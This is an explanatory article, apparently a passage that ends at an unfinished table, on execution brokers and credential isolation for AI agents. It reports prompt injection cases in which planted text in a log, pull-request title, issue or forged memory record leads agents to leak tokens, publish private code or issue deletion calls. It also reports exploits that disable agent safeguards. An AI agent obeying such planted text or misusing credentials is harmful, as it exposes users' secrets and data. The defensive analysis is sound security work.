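# Execution brokers and credential isolation for AI agents

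## What is an execution broker, and which older security ideas does it apply?

An execution broker is a trusted program that sits between an AI agent and the outside services it acts on. The broker holds the keys, passwords or tokens those services require, checks each of the agent's requests, and carries out the permitted ones itself. The agent receives the results but never the credentials. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) uses the term for a system that changes cloud infrastructure on behalf of agents. The same design works for databases, mail accounts and code hosts, and most of its parts are decades older than language models.

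An agent is a language model and the program that runs the actions specified in the model's output. *AgentFlow* (2026), a paper on analysing such programs, stresses the loop between the two, in which the model's output triggers an action and the result shapes what the model does next. The target is the outside system that the action affects, and a credential is any data that the target accepts as proof of authority.

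### One tool call, from text to effect

A language model produces text, and other software has to act on it. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, developer documentation for its Claude models, describes a contract in which the developer specifies the available operations, the model chooses when to call them, and the developer's code or Anthropic's servers run them. The model's structured request to run an operation is called a tool call.

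For example, a user might ask an agent to report a bug on a code host such as GitHub by opening an issue, which is an entry in the project's list of problems. The request goes through six steps.

1. The program around the model sends it the conversation so far and a list of the tools on offer, with the inputs that each tool takes.
2. The model writes a tool call: the name of a tool, say "create issue", and the inputs, here a repository (the project's store of code), a title and a description.
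3. The program reads the name and the inputs out of the model's output and picks the matching piece of code.
4. That code builds a request to the code host and attaches a credential, usually a token in the request's header.
5. The code host checks the token, creates the issue under the account to which the token belongs, and returns the issue's number.
6. The program adds the number to the conversation, and the model carries on from there.

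The credential matters only in steps 4 and 5. The model can write a valid tool call without seeing it. The sample call in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* contains a tool name, an identifier, and an input made up of a city and a temperature unit. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to tools, has a similar format. The body of a sample request that the Agentic AI Foundation published contains the tool's name, its arguments, and details about the protocol version and the client. Neither sample contains a secret for the target.

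Who holds the credential depends on where the code of step 4 runs. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, some tools run in the developer's application, while others, such as web search, run on Anthropic's infrastructure. Under the Model Context Protocol, a separate server program receives the call and can hold the credential. Developers therefore have some choice about where to keep the credential, and a broker is one option.

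### The same issue, with a token and with a broker

In the simplest setup, the developer puts the code host's token in an environment variable, a named value that the operating system passes to the programs it starts. The code in step 4 reads the variable and creates the issue. But many agents also have a tool that runs shell commands, and those commands normally receive the same variables. A short command can therefore print the token into the conversation, and the agent can then send it anywhere it can send text.

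A token of this kind is a bearer credential, which means that anyone who holds it can use it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that with fixed API keys (the long-lived secret strings that many services issue to programs), the service cannot tell the intended agent from a compromised program or a call planted by an attacker.

Attackers cause such calls by prompt injection, which means placing text in the agent's input that redirects the agent. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to read a log file. The attacker supplies text telling the agent that it must first read a different file and should ignore earlier instructions denying access to it. The attacker needs only a way to get text to the model, such as a bug report that the agent will read, and doesn't need access to the agent's computer.

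The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports one explanation for why prompt injection works. The model receives tool definitions and user instructions as the same kind of tokens, although the two have very different consequences for security. Nothing in the input reliably marks which text is a command and which is only data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that the model cannot provide the enforcement itself and that a deterministic mechanism around it must.

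The same agent could instead open the same issue through a broker. The broker runs as a separate process, perhaps on another machine, and the agent cannot read its memory or files. The agent sends it the tool call. The broker checks that this agent may perform the operation and that the repository is on the list for the current task. It then attaches the token, sends the request to the code host, and returns the issue's number. If a planted instruction makes the agent print its environment variables, the token is not among them. If the instruction makes the agent try to delete the repository, the broker refuses the request. An instruction to open a misleading issue in the permitted repository would still succeed, because the broker cannot distinguish that request from a legitimate one.

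GitHub has built part of this pattern into its agent workflows. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the agent connects to a read-only server, a separate job with its own permission controls performs the writes, and a gateway uses an allow-list to limit which tools the agent can see.

### Deciding, holding and executing

A broker may combine three jobs that other designs give to separate components: deciding whether the rules permit a request, holding the credential, and carrying out the action.

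Deciding whether to allow an action requires no secret, and in the system that He and Yu built, a gateway separate from the broker makes much of that decision. In their running example, an agent proposes opening port 443 in a cloud firewall to a range of internal addresses. The gateway compares the proposal with the company's firewall policy and, if it passes, signs a certificate for it. When the broker later receives the request, it verifies the signature and checks that the request matches the certificate, that nobody has revoked the approval, and that the state of the network has not changed too much since the approval. The broker refuses if, for example, the company has since shut down the subnet. If every check passes, it obtains a short-lived credential for that one firewall group, makes the change and records the outcome.

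The certificate alone would not stop an agent that also had a standing credential, one that stays valid between tasks. The agent could call the cloud service directly without going through the gateway, and He and Yu say the certificate would then become a record for auditors after the fact. Their guarantee therefore applies only if the cloud service rejects every identity outside the broker's path.

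A system that only holds the credential is not much better. An ordinary secrets vault keeps a key safe until an authorised program asks for it, and after that the program has the key. If the program is an agent, the key is no longer isolated from it. If a system holds the credential and executes requests without deciding which to allow, the agent cannot read the token but can still do everything the token permits.

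The broker has a good reason to carry out the action itself rather than lend the agent a very narrow credential, because even that credential may permit more than was approved. In the firewall case, Amazon's cloud can tie a temporary credential to a single operation on a single firewall group, but its permission rules may not be able to limit which port the holder can open, or to which addresses. An agent approved for port 443 could then open another port. He and Yu therefore send such requests through the broker's proxy, which compares the exact port and address range with the approved ones just before forwarding the request.

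In *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), each agent does carry a token, but the broker checks it on every call, independently of the model. The token covers only the agent's sub-task, expires quickly, and is bound to the identity of the agent that received it, so someone who steals it cannot use it from elsewhere. An attacker who takes over the agent itself can still do whatever the token allows.

### The reference monitor

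The idea of a checkpoint that a program cannot avoid comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson explained that the main defence until then had been to keep outsiders out. That defence fails against a malicious user who has legitimate access and can run his own programs. An agent under prompt injection is in much the same position, because it already has real permissions and may run commands from text that a stranger wrote.

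Anderson's remedy was the reference monitor. It checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The mechanism must meet three requirements: nothing it governs can tamper with it, the system always invokes it, and it is small enough to analyse and test completely.

Anderson used a Honeywell computer of the time to show how hard these requirements are to satisfy together. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system mostly ran with that check suspended, even while doing work for a user, so the system did not always invoke the check. Counting the operating system as part of the checking mechanism would answer this objection, but the mechanism would then contain between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. Anderson's general rule was that any program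 exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and must meet the same requirements.

To act as a reference monitor, a broker must check every action on the target. The model and any code it can influence must be unable to alter that check, and the code that performs the check must be short enough for someone to verify.

*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) applies Anderson's criteria to current agents and finds that only defences outside the model can be both tamper-proof and impossible to bypass. This rules out the simplest defence, an instruction telling the agent to leave other repositories alone, because the attacker can add text to the same input. A second language model that checks the agent's actions is harder to classify. The attacker cannot edit that model but can try to influence it through the text of the action it judges. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* objects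 that letting a language model write the policy makes it harder to meet the requirement that people be able to verify the mechanism.

### Complete mediation and least privilege

In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight design principles, which they offered as warnings rather than absolute rules. One of them, complete mediation, is that the system checks every access to every protected object for authority. They concluded that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should be suspicious of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. He and Yu's broker does remember the current policy version and revocation status, but for at most five seconds. To apply complete mediation, a broker must identify the sender of every request,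 including retries and maintenance work, and check the request against up-to-date rules.

Least privilege is the principle that every program should run with only the privileges its job requires, which limits the damage from an accident or error. Under this principle, the broker's credential must reach only the targets and operations that its agents need, and each agent must be able to use only its own share of those targets and operations.

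Saltzer and Schroeder also argued for keeping protection mechanisms small and simple, because a mistake that opens an unwanted path does not show up in normal use, when users do not try improper paths. For example, an agent can file issues through a broker for months without anyone noticing that a forgotten second route to the code host is still open.

The same paper describes the protected subsystem, which is probably the broker's closest ancestor. It is a collection of programs and data in which only those programs can access the data directly, and everyone else must call them at fixed entry points. For example, a user could build one to make a file available only on weekdays between nine and four. A broker protects a credential instead of a file. In 1975 the subsystem and its data were on one computer, whose hardware and operating system could enforce the restriction. But a broker's target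 is usually somewhere else on the network and accepts valid credentials from other callers too, so the broker cannot make itself the only route to the target without help from the target and the network.

### The confused deputy

A program that never gives away its authority can still use it for the wrong person. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) recounts a nearly true story from Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

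Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user and its own permission, and no way to state which one it was using. The code was correct when it was written but became wrong when somebody later gave the compiler the extra permission. Hardy preferred a design with capabilities, in which a single unforgeable item both identifies a file and authorises its use. The user would then have needed to supply authority over the billing file, not just its name.

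A broker uses its own credentials to act for others, which exposes it to the confused deputy problem. If its token covers forty repositories and an agent with rights to only one of them asks for an issue in another, the code host will accept the token and carry out the request. The broker must therefore judge each request by the requester's rights rather than by what its own credential permits. An agent with its own token is also vulnerable, since it acts with its user's authority on text that may come from anyone.

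### The trusted computing base

A system's trusted computing base is the set of components whose failure would break its security claim. Faults in other components may cause problems, but the claim still holds. Under this concept, whoever vouches for a broker must identify everything the claim depends on and keep that set as small as possible.

Relying on an execution broker means trusting more than its own code. He and Yu's prototype has about 4,200 lines of code, excluding tests, which a careful reviewer could read. But its security also depends on the isolated environment in which the broker runs, the broker's private signing key, the store of public keys it uses to check certificates, the database of past requests, and the cloud platform's access control. The database and the access control are much larger than the broker, and the platform's customers have no practical way to inspect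 its access control.

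## What goes wrong when an agent holds its own credentials?

A broker adds components that somebody must trust and maintain. Leaving the credential with the agent is simpler, and according to *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), agents usually inherit whatever keys and tokens are already in the developer's environment.

An agent that holds a credential can do three things with it. It can use the credential for its task, such as filing the bug report its user asked for. It can reveal the credential by printing it, sending it to someone or copying it into a file. It can also use the credential for anything else the target service permits, such as deleting the repository. The developer meant to allow only the first, but possessing a bearer credential lets the agent do all three, because the target service checks the credential and not who is using it or why.

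Disclosure and misuse cause different kinds of damage. Anyone who obtains a disclosed token can use it from any computer until it expires or its owner cancels it. The agent can also misuse a token without disclosing it, for example by using it to delete the repository. A filter that scans outgoing text for secrets would catch some disclosures but no misuse. A short-lived token limits how long either can continue, but the agent can still disclose or misuse it before it expires.

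### How one key spreads

Suppose a developer installs a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server so that an agent can read her company's project tracker. The server needs a credential for the tracker. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) reports that many MCP tools ask the user for a long-term API key, because not every outside service supports OAuth, a standard that lets programs obtain short-term tokens with limited permissions.

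The key then often goes into a configuration file. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* reports that popular setup guides recommend putting keys directly in these files, command-line arguments or connection strings. The company, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, counted 24,008 different secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 were valid.

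The key can get from the file into the model's context, the text that the model reads at each step. The agent might open the file to find out why a connection failed, or run a command that prints the server's settings. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) explains that coding agents also feed error messages, failing tests and logs back into the context so that the model can correct its work. If an error message includes a connection string, the model receives the password in it. Some agents also keep notes between sessions, and a key in those notes can reappear during a task unrelated to the tracker.

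The model may also write the key into a program, which is the quickest way to make the program work. GitGuardian found secrets in 3.2% of the commits (saved changes to code) that developers made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, compared with 1.5% of all public commits on GitHub. The developers still decided what to publish, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the tool rather than from its users or the software they build.

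By this stage the key may be in a configuration file, a log, the agent's notes and a public repository, and deleting one copy leaves the others. Only cancelling the key makes every copy useless, and owners often fail to cancel it. When GitGuardian retested credentials that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

### Leaks in published agent skills

In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for credential leaks in agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that people install to extend an agent. They randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on the marketplace SkillsMP in February 2026.

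The researchers first searched the instructions and code for places where a skill might send, log or store a credential, which left 3,156 candidates. They ran each candidate with Claude Code in an isolated container that held fake credentials, marked so that any leak could be traced to the skill that caused it. Each skill ran three times on an ordinary task and three times on content with a planted instruction, such as a command in a web page to output the key. Three of the researchers then reviewed the 1,427 skills that had behaved suspiciously, comparing what each one did with the behavior described in its documentation.

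They cleared 907 of these because each skill sent a credential to a service that it openly declared and needed. They confirmed 1,708 separate issues in the other 520, which made up 3.1% of the sample. They judged 83 of those skills malicious and attributed the issues in the other 437 to developers' carelessness.

Most of the careless leaks came from ordinary debugging. Console logs, debug messages and similar output accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 issues (73.5%) in the 437 careless skills. When a developer prints a token in a conventional program, it appears on her own screen, but an agent framework captures that output and puts it in the model's context, where anyone who can question the agent can ask for it. One skill for Google Workspace printed both its access token and its refresh token, which can be used to get new access tokens.

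Chen and colleagues say that 466 of the 520 skills (89.6%) leaked through some channel during normal execution. Their abstract describes this figure as a share of leaked credentials, but it is a share of skills. "Normal execution" is also too broad a description, because by their own classification 237 skills behaved normally on the ordinary task and leaked when they met a planted instruction. That leaves at most 283 skills that leaked consistently without an attack, which is still a large number.

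Another 249 issues, in 107 skills, were credentials written directly into the published files. Many developers removed them after the researchers reported the problem, but the credentials remained in more than 50 forks, which are copies of a repository that other people control.

All the skills came from one marketplace, so the 3.1% is not an estimate for agents in general. It may also be too low for that marketplace, because the detailed code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript and did not follow a secret from one variable to another.

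### How common are stored keys?

Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, in which 88% of the servers needed a credential. OAuth accounted for 8.5%, while 53% used a static key, meaning either a fixed API key or a personal access token. A personal access token is a string that a user creates to let a program act with some or all of that user's permissions.

The figures come from a press release by Astrix, a company that sells credential management for AI agents. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) describes the underlying work. The Astrix team downloaded the README files (introductory documentation) of 5,205 GitHub repositories and had a language model classify them, but did not examine the servers' code. About 30% of the repositories did not contain a real server, so the percentages describe fewer than 4,000 servers.

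Skverer doubts the 88%, because the language model was probably wrong about whether some servers needed a credential. The figure includes the 26.4% of servers whose credential type the model could not identify. The gap between static keys and OAuth is more reliable, because even if all of those servers used OAuth, the total for OAuth would be about 35%, well below the 53% for static keys.

The same analysis found that 79% of the API keys reached the server through environment variables. The agent's shell commands may not share the server's variables, but they can often read the configuration file that sets them.

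### An audit of nine agents

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) gives a rare account of what a health technology company found on its own machines. The company, whose subsidiaries serve hospital networks, ran nine agents, each on its own virtual machine. An audit on 11 March 2026 found four high-severity problems, all involving credentials, on three of the machines.

On one machine, a shell start-up file placed 12 API keys in the environment of every program started from that shell. The keys included a GitHub token and credentials for the Amazon service that ran the language model. A start-up file on another machine exposed a key for the same Amazon service. The remaining two findings were configuration files that any account on the machine could read, and such a file contains all of an agent's stored credentials. The other six machines had no findings above low severity.

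On 16 February, nearly a month before the audit, the company had introduced a machine image with tighter permissions on credential files. Evidently the new image did not keep keys out of the wrong places on machines that people and agents kept changing.

The company fixed all four findings the same day by deleting the keys from the start-up files and restricting the configuration files to their owner's account. The clean-up saved backups of the old start-up files, and Maiti does not mention anyone replacing the exposed keys. Restricting the configuration files protected them only from other accounts. The agent still had to read them, so a planted instruction could have made it reveal their contents.

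The auditor was itself an AI agent with remote access to all nine machines, and Maiti acknowledges that this made it the most valuable target in the fleet. Nobody outside the company appears to have checked the findings.

### Five incidents and four kinds of failure

Ganesan examines five publicly reported incidents from 2025 and 2026 and identifies four recurring failures. Ganesan favoured incidents with different mechanisms, so the sample doesn't show how common each failure is. The account relies on other organisations' reports.

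The most basic failure is what Ganesan calls ambient bearer secrets, which are credentials that work from anywhere and that the agent, the programs it starts and any other code on the same machine can read. In the 2025 s1ngularity attack, malicious versions of the software package Nx collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, partly by running AI tools already installed there to search for secrets. A 2026 attack called Comment and Control used the title of a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) to hijack coding agents running in automated build systems. The agents leaked secrets from their environment through the code host itself.

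A credential's scope is too broad when it permits far more than the task needs, or lasts far longer. In 2025, a malicious issue in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents in a public pull request. The agent's single token covered every repository the user could reach. The attacker misused the token through the agent and never obtained it.

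The Shai-Hulud worm, a self-spreading program, both exposed credentials and misused them. It stole tokens for GitHub and for npm, a registry of JavaScript packages, and used them to publish itself in packages that its victims maintained. The publishing tokens were long-lived and worked from any machine. A later wave compromised 6,943 machines. GitGuardian analysed data from that wave and found 294,842 copies of 33,185 different secrets, an average of nearly nine each.

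A third failure is that the safeguards run inside the agent they are supposed to restrain. Ganesan cites exploits against coding agents in 2025 and 2026. Some used branch names to extract tokens, some used settings files in a repository to bypass the prompt asking whether the user trusts the project, and others escaped the limits on where the agent could write. In each case, the repository's contents could disable the safeguard.

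The last failure is missing attribution, where a service cannot tell the agent's actions from those of the person whose credential the agent uses. This would make all five incidents harder to investigate, though Ganesan does not name it as the root cause of any of them.

The Nx and Shai-Hulud attacks are weaker evidence about agents than the other incidents, because both relied on malicious packages and could have stolen keys from a developer who had never used an agent. Agents add to this older problem by reading text from strangers and by giving an intruder a convenient search tool.

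### Can a well-trained model be trusted with the key?

Many of the leaks above did not depend on the model's judgement, so they could have happened even with a model trained to reliably recognise planted instructions and keep secrets. In the careless skills, a script printed the token before the model had anything to decide, and the Nx packages read keys directly from the disk.

Where the model does decide, its reliability varies widely. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested 15 models on eight scenarios adapted from documented failures of live agents. Each scenario gave the model access to dangerous tools and tried to get it to use them without proper authority. Every model faced each scenario five times, with different settings for output randomness. Kodathala recorded an attempt if the model issued the dangerous call in any of the five runs, so the results measure whether a model could be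 made to fail, not how often it would.

Fourteen models completed all eight scenarios, and they refused in 38% to 100% of them. Claude Fable 5 refused every time. Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive model in the test, refused in four scenarios, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash each refused in three. The fifteenth model, Qwen3 Max, refused in one of the four scenarios it completed before its provider limited further requests. Altogether, the models attempted the dangerous call in 44 of 116 model-scenario pairs. With only eight scenarios, small differences between models tell us little, but the difference between three refusals and eight is large enough to take seriously.

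Training a model to refuse harmful content might not help. The attacks were phrased as ordinary requests and were wrong because of who was asking, so a safety classifier flagged only four of the eight. Good behaviour in a short test also may not carry over to longer work. In a separate experiment, Kodathala hid an instruction to send out data in the middle of a harmless log. DeepSeek V4 Pro ignored the instruction when the log was about 500 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) but followed it at 4,000, 16,000 and 48,000 tokens.

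Kodathala also passed the attempted calls through a gateway whose rules the agent could neither read nor change, and the gateway blocked them all. This outcome was certain because the rules reserved the dangerous tools for the agent's owner, and the test identified the caller as someone else. Kodathala concedes that a deny-by-default policy obviously denies a denied tool, but argues that the result matters because it was the same for all 15 models, however easily each was misled. The test therefore shows the advantage of deciding outside the model which calls to allow, but not how well the gateway would withstand an attacker trying to bypass it.

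### Attempted and executed calls

A tool call is only an attempt until a program with the necessary authority carries it out. If the agent's own program holds the credential and runs whatever the model requests, almost every attempt the credential permits takes effect. The attempt rate then matters a great deal, and it is hard to measure.

Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested agents with a file-deletion tool. A forged record in the agent's memory claimed authority and called for a deletion that conflicted with an instruction to preserve the files. The tool was connected to a simulated system, so no real files were at risk. The paper uses "execution" to mean a deletion call that the model issued.

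The main experiment used 50 differently worded prompts on 29 hosted models, for a total of 14,294 trials. Its result depends heavily on what counts as a failure:

| Which deletion calls count | Average rate across models |
|---|---|
| Calls whose directory contains the protected path (rule fixed before the data were collected) | 1.21% |
| The same, plus calls on a folder above the protected one (rule chosen after seeing the data) | 12.9% |
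| Any deletion call | 20.2% |

Leong could not have chosen the rule behind the lowest figure to suit the results. However, that rule leaves out calls to delete the folder containing the protected files, which would destroy them too. The first version of the paper reported only the 1.21% figure. The October 2026 version gives all three figures and withdraws several earlier interpretations. It also retracts the statement that the code and data were public, so other researchers cannot yet check the work.

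The wording of the attack had an even larger effect. With one fixed text that named the protected directory, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro issued the deletion call in all 150 trials. Without the forged claim of authority, their rates were 0%, 36% and 62%, so two of the three often complied with an unsigned note in memory. Instructions from the operator lowered the rate. When the system prompt prohibited deletion, 15 models issued the call in 1.76% of 7,500 trials, although those trials also used new attack texts. An operator cannot know which of these rates the next attack will produce, and an attacker who can try repeatedly will settle on the wording that works.

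Leong also ran 1,350 trials with an external reference monitor that checked both the records entering the agent's memory and the deletion calls coming out. In 750 of them, the monitor rejected a forged, altered, replayed or unsigned record before any model saw it. In the other 600, the agents attempted 83 deletions outside their authorised area, and none removed a file there. Leong describes this as a check that the code works as designed, not as a measure of how well it resists an attacker who adapts. The monitor also could not judge whether a permitted deletion was a good idea. In a test where the request came through a deputy with valid authorisation, the agent deleted files inside the permitted area in 31 of 42 trials.

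## How can an agent use a service without receiving the credential?

An agent can use a service without holding its key if another program, out of the agent's reach, attaches the key to each request or signs the request on the agent's behalf. Vendors and researchers have built or proposed several designs for this. The designs differ a lot in what they protect, although their creators tend to describe them all as keeping the secret away from the agent.

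The arrangements differ in whether code under the agent's influence, such as a shell command it runs, can read the secret. They also differ in whether anyone can use the credential without going through the broker, and in how narrowly they constrain each request.

### Short-lived tokens and hardware-held keys

The smallest change from common practice is to keep giving the agent a credential, but one that permits less and expires sooner. HashiCorp, whose Vault software stores and issues secrets for companies, recommends this in *Secure agent permissions with Vault* for agents that work on a person's behalf. In its design, an agent can do only what three limits all allow: the person's own permissions, the company's ceiling for agents acting on someone's behalf, and a list of permissions for the current session, carried in the agent's token. For example, an agent helping a developer who can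 read forty databases might get a token that works for only one. HashiCorp says tokens in this design last minutes instead of days or weeks.

The agent can still disclose such a token before it expires, but it cannot copy a key held in hardware. Ganesan's Agent Authenticator takes this idea from passkeys, which let people sign in to websites without a password. A passkey's private key often stays in a security chip, and the browser determines which website it can sign for, so a fake site cannot obtain a signature that works on the real one. In Ganesan's design, a background program with separate privileges keeps a different key in the chip for each pair of agent and service. The software that launches the agent reads the service's address from the live encrypted connection and passes it to this program, so the model can request an action but cannot choose which address the signature is for.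 If a planted instruction sends the agent to an attacker's server, the chip has no key for that server.

A person limits each key by signing a mandate with her own passkey. The mandate lists the permitted services and actions, an expiry date, and any actions that need fresh approval, such as publishing a software package. For each of those actions, she receives a summary on her own device, and her approval covers only that action. The service checks the signature, the mandate and a counter that must increase with every use. It then issues a short-lived access token under the DPoP standard, which requires whoever presents the token to prove that they also have the key, so a thief cannot use a copied token on another machine.

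Malicious software on the agent's own machine cannot copy the key, but it can request signatures from the background program. That program is supposed to reject requests from any process outside the family it launched. Ganesan concedes that most desktop operating systems cannot prove which process made a request, and that an attacker with administrator rights can defeat the check. The check also doesn't stop a hijacked agent, which belongs to the approved family and can obtain signatures for anything the mandate permits without further approval. Ganesan has not yet built the full system, and the design needs support from each service or its identity provider. Without that support, the background program would obtain an ordinary token through a broker and keep it from the model.

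### Giving the secret to a running program

Sometimes the agent is writing the program that needs the secret. For example, a web application needs its database password to run, but the developer would rather not paste it into a conversation with the agent. The password-manager company 1Password offers an integration for this with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *1Password is now a trusted access layer for OpenAI’s Codex* (Kromhout van der Meer and Menke, 2026) describes the integration step by step.

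The developer asks Codex to set up the application. Codex connects to a Model Context Protocol server on her computer and creates an Environment, 1Password's term for a named set of secrets. Codex can list the secrets' names and use those names in the project's configuration, but the server never returns their values. 1Password then provides a .env file, the usual place for a program's settings, and the application reads the password from that file when it runs.

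According to 1Password's documentation, the file is a named pipe, which looks like a file but passes data directly from one program to another, so its contents never reach the disk. The first time a program reads it, 1Password asks the user for approval. That approval lasts until 1Password locks and covers every process, because 1Password does not distinguish between them. 1Password suggests testing the setup by printing the file in a terminal.

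An agent with a shell tool can normally print the file too. Once the developer has unlocked it for her application, a planted instruction could make the agent put the password into the conversation without another prompt to warn her. According to 1Password's press announcement, the secrets go to an authorised process for one execution or session, which suggests tighter control than the documentation describes.

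Restricting the file to the application's own process would help only a little, because the agent writes the application. An agent under an attacker's influence could add a line that logs the password the next time the application runs. The integration keeps the password out of configuration files and commits, which prevents much of the accidental copying described earlier. But it does not isolate the password from the agent or check what the application does with the password after reading it.

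### Replacing a placeholder on the way out

A proxy can keep the real key away from both the agent and the programs it writes. Infisical, a secrets management company, built Agent Proxy to intercept an agent's web requests and add credentials before forwarding them. The agent needs no code changes, because a launch command points its web clients at the proxy.

Infisical's *Proxied Services* describes two ways for a proxy to add a credential to an agent's request. In header rewriting, the proxy sets the header that carries the credential, replacing any value the agent put there. In credential substitution, the agent receives a dummy value and the proxy swaps it for the real one. Substitution is needed for services such as Telegram, which expects a bot's token in the URL. It also helps with client programs that won't send a request without something that looks like a key. Docker uses a similar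 proxy for its agent sandboxes. The sandbox contains a dummy value, and a proxy on the host computer overwrites the header with the real key.

Encryption would normally prevent a proxy from editing these requests. Infisical's *Security & Architecture* explains that the agent's machine is set to trust a certificate authority created for the organisation. The proxy can then present its own certificate for each site, decrypt the request and add the key. It opens a second encrypted connection to the real service, checking that service's certificate as usual.

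The operator specifies which hosts receive each key and can limit the key to certain paths, such as everything under `api.stripe.com/v1/`. By default, the proxy forwards requests to any other host without a credential, so the agent can still read documentation and install packages. A stricter setting blocks those requests.

Substitution can expose the real credential, a risk that header rewriting avoids. The proxy replaces every copy of the placeholder in the parts of the request that the operator selects, which can be the path, query, headers or body. If the operator selects the body for requests to a code host, the agent could open an issue with the placeholder in its description. The proxy would then insert the real token, and the code host would publish it. Infisical calls this selection the security boundary. An operator should select only the part where the service expects the credential.

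The people who configure the proxy can also leak secrets. If someone could attach any secret to any host, she could send a secret she isn't allowed to read to a server she controls. Infisical therefore lets people add a secret to a proxied service only if they have permission to read it.

Maiti's plan for the healthcare company's agents puts the proxy in a sidecar, a separate container that runs alongside the agent's own. To call Anthropic's model, the agent sends its request to `localhost:8443/v1/messages`, an address on its own machine. The sidecar adds the API key, forwards the request to `api.anthropic.com` and returns the response. It also limits the rate, size and destinations of requests. Since the agent addresses the sidecar directly, the sidecar should not need to intercept encrypted traffic meant for another address. Maiti describes the migration to this architecture as still under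 way, so the nine agents may not all have used it.

Infisical has since deprecated Agent Proxy in favour of Agent Vault, which works on the same principle. Its operator groups services into access bundles and can restrict each service to certain HTTP methods, for example allowing requests that read data but not those that delete it. Infisical warns that Agent Vault does not sandbox the agent, and recommends running the proxy on a different machine.

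### Naming a connector

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) describe, in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, a design in which the agent doesn't even receive a placeholder. They work for Corvic, whose Security Vault stores each outside service as a connector, a record containing the service's address, the type of connection, the secrets and the headers that carry them. When the agent runs code, that code receives only a list of connector identifiers.

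Suppose the operator grants an agent the GitHub connector. The agent's code requests the user profile from `api.github.com` without an Authorization header. Corvic's software adds the header after the request leaves the agent's process, and GitHub responds as it would to any signed-in user. If the same code calls another website, the software does not attach the GitHub credential. The researchers' own small test of the product was consistent with this description.

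This is close to Infisical's header rewriting. In both, the agent never controls where the secret goes in the request, so it cannot use a placeholder to copy the secret into an issue.

Even when a credential is limited to one host, the agent can still do everything the credential permits there. Kenney and colleagues used their own judgement to score eight threats before and after adding the vault, on a scale where 25 is the worst. The score for sending a credential to the wrong site fell from 20 to 4, but the score for connectors with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. They recommend using separate accounts for reading and writing, and checking each request's method, path and contents outside the model.

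### A broker that builds the request

Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) build those checks into the broker in *CapSeal*. They argue that a general-purpose proxy leaves the agent too free to redirect requests, change their contents or slip credentials into loosely checked fields. CapSeal instead uses typed executors, components that each carry out one kind of action under rules specific to it. The prototype has one executor for web requests and one for commands on remote machines.

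The agent acts through a capability, which in CapSeal is permission to perform one narrow kind of action. The broker gives the agent a handle for each capability. The handle is a reference that contains no secret. Each action goes through six stages:

1. **Registration.** The agent opens a session, and the broker records which process is on the other end of the connection.
2. **Capability request.** The agent states what it intends to do, which secret the action needs (by name) and the limits it will work within, such as a host and path.
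3. **Policy evaluation.** The broker's policy engine grants the request, denies it or requires additional approval.
4. **Invocation.** The agent presents its handle with the contents of the request.
5. **Mediated execution.** The broker checks the invocation against the session and the capability, adds the secret and performs the action.
6. **Audit export.** The broker produces cryptographic evidence that the action is in its log, which is designed to reveal later changes.

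The agent proposes its own limits in the second stage, so a hijacked agent can ask for wide ones. If the policy approves whatever agents ask for, the later checks will enforce limits that are far too loose.

**Session binding** stops an attacker from using a stolen handle. The agent and the broker communicate through a Unix domain socket, a connection between programs on the same computer. The operating system identifies the calling process to the broker, so a program cannot simply claim to be the agent. A handle works only in the session and on the connection for which the broker issued it. A stranger who finds a handle in a public log therefore cannot use it, whereas an exposed API key would work from anywhere.

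**Replay protection** guards against an attacker who records a valid invocation and resends it, perhaps to repeat a payment. Each invocation includes a sequence number that must increase, a random value that the agent may use only once, and a timestamp in milliseconds. The broker accepts the invocation only if the session is active, the handle is valid and unexpired, all three values pass its freshness checks, and the agent has not exceeded its call quota. These checks do not stop a hijacked agent from making new, correctly numbered calls in its own session.

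CapSeal runs on the same computer as the agent, so its security depends on the operating system keeping the two apart. Jin and colleagues' threat model excludes attackers with administrator rights, who could read the secret from the broker's memory.

### One web request through CapSeal

An agent might want another language model to summarise a bug report. Jin and colleagues give a sample capability request for this kind of service. The request is for permission to send POST requests, which submit data, to the path `/v1/chat/completions` on `api.example.com`. It specifies the secret `OPENAI_API_KEY` and a schema, which formally describes the fields allowed in the body of a POST request.

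Once the policy engine has approved the capability, the agent sends its invocation. The information then passes between the agent, the broker and the service as follows:

| Step | What it contains |
|---|---|
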